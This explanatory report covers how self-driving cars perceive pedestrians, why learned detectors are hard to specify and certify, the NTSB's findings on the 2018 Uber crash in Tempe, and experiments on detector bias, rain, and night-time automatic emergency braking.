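# Self-driving cars that learn to see: safety certification, shared standards and public disclosure

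## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and how cars are certified

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software do the driving. Engineers and regulators call this equipment an automated driving system (ADS). While active, it performs the whole driving task without a human driver. The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. This report calls the lower levels driver assistance, where the system steers or brakes while a human supervises at all times. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role.

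The FIA, the world federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake advanced hands-free systems for self-driving ones, even though the driver remains responsible for the car.

Most ADSs work only under the conditions their developers designed them for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. An ODD might be the streets of one city below 60 km/h, by day or night but not in dense fog. A claim that an ADS is safe applies only within its ODD.

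### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. The car's cameras record her shape and colour in pixels but don't directly measure her distance. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to produce a cloud of points, each at a known distance. Its radar does much the same with radio waves, though more coarsely, and also uses the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast she is approaching or receding.

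Perception software turns these signals into an object list, which records what is around the car and where. Detection locates each object, and classification assigns it to a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Many neural networks do both in one pass. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which each entry holds the object's class, height, width and distance from the car, along with the time of sensing and a confidence level. The camera and lidar each produce their own list.

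Tracking then links the woman's entry in one frame to her entry in the next, which gives her speed and direction. Prediction extends that movement a few seconds ahead. Planning compares her likely path with the car's and selects braking, which a controller converts into brake pressure. An error can occur at any stage. She may be missing from the list, or listed with the wrong speed or as a cyclist, whose movement the software predicts differently. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the walkers in the training data.

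In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculated a simplified braking distance of 22 metres for a car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second). The car covers about 4 metres during the 0.4 seconds of processing, then 12 metres while braking. The second figure comes from the formula v²/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction between tyre and road, set at a low 0.3, and g is gravity. The total also includes 4 metres for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car and a margin of 2 metres. Each second of delay in detection adds about 8 metres.

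The last steps of the chain are often ordinary rule-based software. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, studied a minimal system of this kind, in which a learned pedestrian detector feeds a rule-based controller that brakes when a pedestrian is within a threshold distance. The controller can be free of faults and still fail to brake for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

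Developers therefore use several sensors and several algorithms. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described running them in parallel, reasoning that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a hundred, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in ten thousand. But if the same conditions cause both to fail, the joint rate can be as high as one in a hundred. Aslam and colleagues' monitor, which compares the camera's list with the lidar's while the car drives, has a related limit. It detects only disagreements between the lists, so it can't flag a pedestrian missing from both.

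### Training a detector

A pedestrian detector is a learned component, software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from written rules about what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. People first go through thousands of street photographs and draw a box round every pedestrian. These boxes are the labels, and training treats them as correct.

Feifel and colleagues trained their networks in a typical way. They began with networks that others had trained to sort everyday photographs, and trained them further on CityPersons, a public collection of labelled street scenes. For each image, the network predicts where the centres of pedestrians lie and how tall the pedestrians are. A formula called the loss measures the gap between these predictions and the boxes drawn by humans, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink that gap. The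 researchers repeated this for up to 50,000 steps, varying the images' brightness and contrast so that the network would not depend on one kind of light. From each run they kept the version that scored best on the validation images. They reported results on those same images, so the scores are probably a little too high.

Scoring needs conventions too. A predicted box counts as a hit if the area it shares with the labelled box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The miss rate is then

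miss rate = missed pedestrians / (missed pedestrians + found pedestrians).

How many pedestrians a detector misses depends partly on its confidence threshold. The network gives each box a confidence score, and the engineer chooses the score below which the software discards boxes. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, and braking for something that isn't there is also dangerous. Researchers therefore average the miss rate over several fixed rates of false alarm. On that measure, the best detector in Feifel and colleagues' 2022 comparison missed 8.7% of pedestrians on the standard test subset and 32.6% of heavily hidden ones. Newer detectors may well do better, but the paper's criticism of the standard subset would still apply. The subset leaves out people who are small in the image or more than 35% hidden, and its rules can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front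 of the car.

These scores are also for single images. A moving car captures many images a second, so it has many chances to detect the same woman, but whatever hid her in one image is likely to hide her in the next.

End-to-end systems merge the steps from sensor to brake. One large network takes in the sensor data and outputs either a planned path or the steering and braking commands themselves. Its developers train it largely on recordings of driving and score how it drives, so it need not draw boxes around objects. Such a network can keep information that an object list throws away, such as the fact that a woman is looking at her phone. It is also harder to inspect, because an inspector can't check whether the woman was on an object list unless the developers add one as a side output. Her presence is otherwise spread over millions of internal numbers.

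### The missing specification

Compare two requirements for a car: "stop within 40 metres" and "recognise every pedestrian".

The first is complete once it includes a few more details, such as the speed, the load and the road surface. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines stopping distance as the distance from the point where force is applied to the brake control to the point where the vehicle has fully stopped. Two independent test teams measuring the same car should therefore get nearly the same answer.

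The second requirement is hard to specify because "pedestrian" is hard to define. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with a dictionary definition, a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but it also includes passengers visible through the windows of a bus, for whom the car should not brake. Public datasets differ in whom they label as pedestrians, so detectors trained on different datasets in effect learn different definitions. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of such datasets, some count riders as pedestrians, and Caltech, an early and widely used dataset, includes a seated person and someone walking inside an enclosed bridge above the street.

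Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that rules can only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", which also need examples, so more careful wording would not fully solve the problem. This is why engineers use machine learning, and also why the result is hard to certify.

According to the white paper, the dataset must count as part of the specification and therefore meet the standards for any specification, including completeness. Salay and Czarnecki argue, in effect, that a training set cannot serve as a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, including ones nobody has thought of, while a training set is a finite list with no guarantee of resembling the other cases. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a complete dataset would answer this objection, but nobody knows how to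 show that a dataset is complete.

Engineers can write a partial specification. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes listing what the system must perceive about a pedestrian (pose, extent, movement, activity) and what may interfere (lighting, clothing, crowding, objects in the way). The specification would also set a required detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay for each kind of scenario. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents the safety argument for an experimental emergency-braking system, includes a requirement of this sort. The software must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision, as measured by radar, is less than four seconds. The four-second threshold is easy to test, but "pedestrians" and "all valid scenarios" remain open to interpretation.

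Regulators can also replace the pedestrian with an object they can specify. FMVSS 127, the American standard for automatic emergency braking, tests cars against a pedestrian test mannequin built to published specifications. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, adopted the standard in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The test is repeatable and surely worth having, but it doesn't measure how a car will respond to a child in a raincoat.

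### Verification, validation and three over n

Engineers put two different questions to a finished product. Verification asks whether it was built to its specification, and validation whether it is safe in actual use. A notation that Bennaceur and colleagues take from software engineering keeps the two apart:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is what people want (no collisions with pedestrians), S is the machine's specification, and D is a set of assumptions about the world, such as that pedestrians are visible. The line means that if D holds, a machine that meets S will achieve R. Verification checks whether the machine meets S, and validation tests whether meeting S achieves R on real roads, where D may be false.

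A learned detector lacks much of its specification, which makes it harder to verify. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, recommends methods for verifying and testing software. Salay and Czarnecki calculated that about half of these methods cannot be used without a specification. Training cannot replace verification, because it is designed to make the model agree with its training data, as far as the model and the learning procedure allow.

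Validation therefore matters more. Bennaceur and colleagues used a driving simulator to vary the weather and pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of crossing, and looked for cases where the car failed to brake properly. They found failures involving children, failures involving people crossing from left to right, and failures in bad weather. A developer can respond by changing the machine, restating the requirement or tightening the assumptions, for example by excluding extreme fog from the ODD. Tightening the assumptions is legitimate and takes the least work on paper, but excluding extreme fog works on the road only if the car can detect it.

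Then there is the matter of how much a run of successes proves. Suppose each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the trials are independent. The probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, find the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (For 99% confidence the 3 becomes about 4.6.)

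If a car meets 300 pedestrians in tests and brakes correctly for all of them, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/300, or 1%. A car that failed once in a hundred times would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and both conditions are hard to meet in driving. Trials that share the same circumstances are not independent, so 300 runs at one mannequin on one dry afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 300. To be representative, the trials must include each situation in the proportion in which the car will meet it in use. Suppose that 2% of the people the car will meet use wheelchairs, that the detector misses every one of them, and that the test included none. The car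 passes all 300 trials and the formula gives a limit of 1%, but the true failure rate is 2%. Strictly, the result also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Retraining changes the detector, and how far the old trials still apply to it is debatable.

### Who approves a car

Type approval is one of the two main ways governments let cars onto the market. An authority assesses a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The European Union uses this system, and Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets the procedure and technical requirements for all new vehicles and their parts, according to EUR-Lex, the Union's law database. A 1958 United Nations agreement, since revised, provides for countries to recognise one another's approvals.

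The United States relies on self-certification. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards through a compliance testing programme it has run since 1968. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* states that the agency does not certify vehicles, and defends self-certification as cheaper, quicker and able to bring new safety technology to buyers sooner. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents carmakers and is not a neutral party, describes the American system as "trust-but verify" and the other system as the reverse.

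Either method works for brakes, because both can use a required stopping distance. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to vehicles without manual controls, which would still have to meet the stopping distances. Perception has no comparable number, so a type-approval authority has to judge whatever evidence the manufacturer brings, often in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles needs a standard to certify against, and NHTSA was still developing safety performance rules for ADS vehicles when the trade publication Just Auto reported on the brake proposal. Also in June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation, according to UN News' *New global rules clear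 the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

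## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian detected but misread

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away.

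The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. The NTSB's public file on the crash also includes its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which describes the software in more detail.

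The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a roof lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. It was on its second lap of a mapped test route. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and the car was travelling at about the speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). These conditions were within the ODD, which allowed night driving at up to that speed. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

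### Six seconds of changing labels

NTSB investigators reconstructed the following timeline from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
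| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The safety driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun to slow before that only because its route turned right at the next junction.

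The predictions went wrong because of how the software used its labels. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal assigned to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was given the goal of travelling along it. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

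Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history, including the woman's speed and direction. The radar had estimated her speed at first detection, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar registered her as a new object of unknown speed. Even when a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted the wrong path, because it projected that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and she was walking across the lanes.

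The software labelled the pedestrian "other" 1.5 seconds before impact and therefore assumed she was not moving. It planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked.

A self-driving car has to detect an object, which means registering that it is there and where, and then interpret it, which means working out what it is and what it will probably do next. The Tempe car detected the woman in time to stop but misinterpreted her until it was too late. A miss rate would describe this failure poorly. She would count as missed in a test of pedestrian detection, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian, but as found in a test of obstacle detection. Neither test would cover the path the software predicted for her, even though the car could have avoided her without the right label, because a line through her successive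 positions led into its lane.

### The assumption about crosswalks

The right label might not have been enough either. Uber's software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The assumptions about the world, which Bennaceur and colleagues call D, included one that was false on this street.

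The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to it, but a brick pattern there looked like a path. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on this stretch in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

Uber had left jaywalkers out of its software, although it knew that people crossed at the crash site and in places like it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them.

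Machine learning was therefore only part of the problem. PBL, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list, argued in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that an ordinary hazard identification exercise would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories. This seems right about the categories and the crosswalk rule, which engineers could have questioned at a desk. It is less clear that the exercise would have predicted the unstable labels, because investigators did not report why those kept changing. The NTSB is also inconsistent about the label "pedestrian". In one passage it attributes the failure to apply the label to the missing crosswalk, while in another it states that the system could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not expect them to jaywalk.

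### A second without braking

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it was designed not to brake for the next second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". Its engineers worried that the developing system would detect hazards that weren't there and brake violently, so the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began.

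After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (engineers call this rate jerk). Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

By then the car was too close to stop in time. It was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even at the full 7 m/s², stopping takes v²/(2a) = 19.3²/14, or about 27 metres. The jerk limit lengthened that distance, because braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h,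 which is much more survivable.

With a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away, the car could have stopped in time by braking at 2.7 m/s². The alternating labels were a sign that the software could not identify what was ahead, so slowing down would have been sensible. But the software treated each new label as fact and did not brake in response to the uncertainty.

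The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by physically reconstructing the crash. In its tests, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

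### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

Footage from the car's cameras shows the woman emerging from darkness only 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the street at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggests. They concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking in time.

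The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of safety drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in the field.

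The NTSB's list of contributing factors also included the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

Placing the safety driver first among the causes is debatable. Her conduct was plainly dangerous and broke company rules, but the NTSB itself wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had made a single driver its main defence in an emergency. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

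### Voluntary reports

Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated cars with a person inside. The governor suspended Uber's testing after the crash, but the state had not changed its rules when the NTSB issued its report in November 2019, so other companies could still test as Uber had.

NHTSA had no federal safety standard for an ADS. It invited developers to publish self-assessments covering 12 topics, including how their systems detected and responded to objects, but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Ensar Becic, who led the NTSB's work on the car's automation, said some "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

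The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including ways to keep safety drivers attentive. It urged Arizona to require a permit application that included a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review the application before issuing a permit.

NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter of 6 March. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information for safety, and it considered voluntary disclosure the quickest route to transparency. The lack of consensus is a fair objection where perception is concerned, and the NTSB also admitted that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to develop. It is a weaker reason not to check whether a company supervises its safety drivers, because an inspector could do that without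 such a measure.

NHTSA asked the NTSB to record its reply as acceptable, but the NTSB did not. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated in April 2026, lists both recommendations to NHTSA as open with an "unacceptable response", and those to Arizona as still awaiting a response. The NTSB has closed two other recommendations, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. One, closed in December 2020, asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to spread the same advice to other states. The other, closed in April 2024, asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. Another developer has bought the Uber unit.

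The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda includes a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would start by asking the public how to assess the safety performance of an ADS. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in Smart Cities Dive that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely.

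### Which faults can recur

Uber corrected the most obvious design faults before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency even when it could not prevent the collision. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When the company replayed the crash with a later version of its software, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had already studied this crash in detail, so the result, though encouraging, is weak evidence about how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

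Standards have also widened in scope. The car did much of what its designers intended, so the crash falls more under SOTIF than functional safety. UL 4600, which was nearing approval when the NTSB reported, is a standard for safety cases in which developers argue that the whole vehicle is safe. But it focuses on finished products, and the NTSB did not expect it to give full guidance on road testing, which is what Uber was doing in Tempe.

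A learned system could acquire the same crosswalk assumption without anyone writing it down. Uber's engineers could find their rule and replace it. But a network that learns to predict movement from recordings in which nearly everyone crosses at crosswalks may assign a very low probability to crossings elsewhere, and this won't be visible in its code. Developers have to test for it with enough examples of people crossing in unusual places. A network that never assigns labels would avoid the fault of losing an object's history when its label changes, but its forecast of where a person is heading could still change sharply from one moment to the next. Interpretation also matters after an impact. In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car's software misidentified the type of collision.

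Every ADS must also balance late braking against unnecessary braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake.

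## Experiments on what pedestrian and traffic-sign detectors miss

An investigation like the one at Tempe explains one failure in one car. Experiments can show how often a failure occurs and which conditions cause it, although many test only part of the car. Researchers run a detector on stored photographs in some experiments, and in others they drive a production car towards a dummy and record whether it stops.

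### Who the detectors miss

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) compared how often eight published detectors missed different groups of people in 8,311 street photographs. Four of the detectors look for many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The researchers labelled people as adults or children and as male or female, and took skin-tone labels for 3,513 people from an existing dataset. They left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or more than slightly hidden, so the remaining people were fairly easy to detect.

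The detectors did worst on children, missing 46.6% of them on average, compared with 26.9% of adults. All eight missed children more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The researchers had only 591 labels for children against 19,524 for adults, so for the final version of the paper they checked whether this imbalance had distorted the result. When they randomly discarded up to 80% of the adult labels, the average gap stayed at 20 to 21 percentage points.

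The skin-tone gap reported in the first version of the paper mostly disappeared in the final version, which Li and colleagues retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The first version reported that the detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. Almost all of that gap came from two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 points. The average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a point. In the final version, YOLOX missed fewer than 5% of dark-skinned pedestrians at every level of image contrast, down from 39% in the first version, and the average gap across all eight detectors was below one point at each level. Some detectors still had larger gaps, but several of these missed light-skinned people more often. YOLOX's 31-point gap was probably an error in the first analysis, and people who cite the paper for the claim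 in its original title are citing a result that Li and colleagues have since replaced.

During the day, detectors missed men and women at similar rates. In the paper's first version, they missed 36.6% of men and 40.1% of women at night, and the final version still warns that detectors miss women more often in poor light.

The study tested the detectors in isolation on single images, without radar, tracking or brakes. It counted misses but not false alarms. Its percentages therefore can't provide a collision rate or a fair ranking of the eight detectors.

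The age gap is likely to carry over to whole cars, though, because its probable cause is size. Children take up fewer pixels than adults, and the researchers found that missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. The height of a person's image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If size were all that mattered, a detector that first picked up a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres would first pick up a 1.1-metre child at 50 × 1.1/1.75, or about 31 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the difference in 1.7 seconds, so even a system that eventually detects every child could have that much less time to brake for one.

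### Rain

The final version also compared 277 photographs taken in rain with 3,800 taken in dry weather. In rain, the average miss rate rose from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children.

Rain affected the two types of detector differently, which the averages don't show. The four pedestrian specialists missed 25% to 33% of adults in dry weather and 45% to 53% in rain. The four general detectors hardly changed, and two of them did slightly better in rain. The researchers suggest that droplets on the camera caused the extra misses, but droplets alone don't explain why only half the detectors got worse. In the smaller group of people with skin-tone labels, the general detectors did get worse in rain. YOLOX, for example, missed 4% of light-skinned pedestrians in dry weather and 17% in rain.

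A sample of 277 photographs is too small to settle this. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests there may have been only 20 such children. The comparison also wasn't controlled, since the rainy photographs show different people on different streets. Photographs of fog and snow were too rare to analyse. The result is best read as a warning that a score from dry days may not hold on wet ones. Wet roads also lengthen the braking distance, so a late detection is more dangerous in rain.

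### What an average conceals

Most published scores pool everyone in a dataset, and children made up only 2.9% of the age labels in this one. Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight detectors, missed about 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children in the final version. Its pooled miss rate is therefore

0.971 × 5.1% + 0.029 × 26.6% ≈ 5.7%.

If the detector had missed every child, the pooled rate would have been only about 7.9%. An engineer comparing detectors on that number alone could choose one that fails to detect any children.

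In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) make the general point that performance scores on fixed datasets hide local failures and do not measure how a model will cope with situations outside the data.

The average also counts all misses equally, although missing a man on the far pavement usually has no consequences and missing him in the car's lane 15 metres ahead may kill him. A detector could therefore improve its score by finding more of the distant people on pavements, without making the car any safer.

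### Ten frames in a row

An average over frames also doesn't show whether a detector's misses are scattered or bunched. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames and a car is approaching someone crossing the road. At ten frames a second, ten misses in a row would leave the software without a detection for one second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres.

If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of ten in a row is

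0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which will never happen in practice. But suppose the misses share a cause. One encounter in a hundred takes place in darkness so deep that the detector fails in every frame, and in the other 99 it never fails. It still misses 1% of frames, but the chance of ten misses in a row is now 1%.

Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. In the middle row of the table, 2% of encounters are difficult. The detector misses 40% of frames in difficult encounters and 0.2% in the others, and the misses within each encounter are independent.

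| How the misses are distributed | Share of frames missed | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly and independently | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Mostly in the 2% of encounters that are difficult | 1% | About 1 in 480,000 |
| All in the 1% of encounters that take place in deep darkness | 1% | 1 in 100 |

A benchmark that reports the share of frames missed would give all three detectors the same score. But in a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day, the first detector would effectively never miss a pedestrian for ten frames in a row, the second would about twice a day, and the third would 10,000 times a day. Few of those people would be in a car's path, but the ratio between the detectors' failure rates would be the same for those who were.

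Engineers can estimate how a detector's misses are distributed by scoring whole encounters instead of single frames. They would count how often the detector misses a person for long enough to matter, with separate counts for cases such as night, rain and children. This takes far more data, because each encounter counts as one trial however many frames it contains.

### The case for tracking, and the altered signs

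Developers reasonably object to studies of single images because no well-designed car acts on one image alone. A tracker keeps a pedestrian on the object list for a while after the detector loses her, and estimates her position from her earlier movement. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can fill a gap left by the camera. The planner can slow the car when its surroundings are unclear. These stages should compensate for most scattered errors, so miss rates like the ones above make a whole car look worse than it is.

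Academic researchers had shown that physical changes to a traffic sign can make recognition models miss it or report a sign that isn't there. Most of that work tested research models. When security researchers tried the published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale, the attacks succeeded much less often overall than they had expected from the earlier work. Some attacks worked reliably against particular functions but not on other systems.

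One probable reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign and its location after reading it once. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker therefore has to prevent a correct reading in every frame until the car has passed. The researchers therefore devised new measures of attack success that account for this memory, and some of their results contradicted claims in earlier papers.

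If the system briefly reads a sign that isn't there, it may store that sign too. Memory therefore makes it harder to hide real signs but could make it easier to plant false ones. Trackers involve the same trade-off. A tracker that keeps an object longer after the detector stops reporting it bridges gaps better, but the car may also brake longer for something that was never there.

These systems were in production cars, but the experiment tested only how they read signs, which is one part of how a car drives. A misread speed limit may only put the wrong number on the dashboard, but it could be dangerous in a car that sets its own speed. Many developers of automated driving systems also store signs in a map, so the software can check what it reads against those records.

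### Braking in the dark

A track test of a production car includes every stage from sensor to brake, so it shows whether the later stages make up for the detector's errors. The systems in these tests must detect a pedestrian and brake in time, as an ADS must, although they are not ADSs themselves.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, introduced a night-time test of automatic braking for pedestrians in 2022. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

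In 2019, AAA, the American motoring association, tested four cars in darkness, and none warned the driver or braked in any of 16 runs. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (AAA, 2025) repeated the test with recent versions of the same models. Each car travelled at 40 km/h on a dry track while an adult dummy crossed in front of it at walking pace. At night the cars used low beams and there were no street lights. The driver released the accelerator after a warning but never touched the brake. The dummy wore ordinary clothes in half the runs and, in the other half, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear.

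The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

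The improvement since 2019 is large, from no collisions avoided at night to 12 in 20. The Camry is the best evidence for the developers' reply, since it avoided the dummy in all 20 runs. If its detector made errors in single frames, the rest of the system compensated for them. But even if the runs were independent, the three-over-n formula would only put the Camry's failure rate below about 15%. At night the car began to brake 13 metres from the dummy on average and stopped only about 1.5 to 2 metres short of it. If it had failed to detect the dummy for one second at the 13-metre point, it would have started braking only about 2 metres away.

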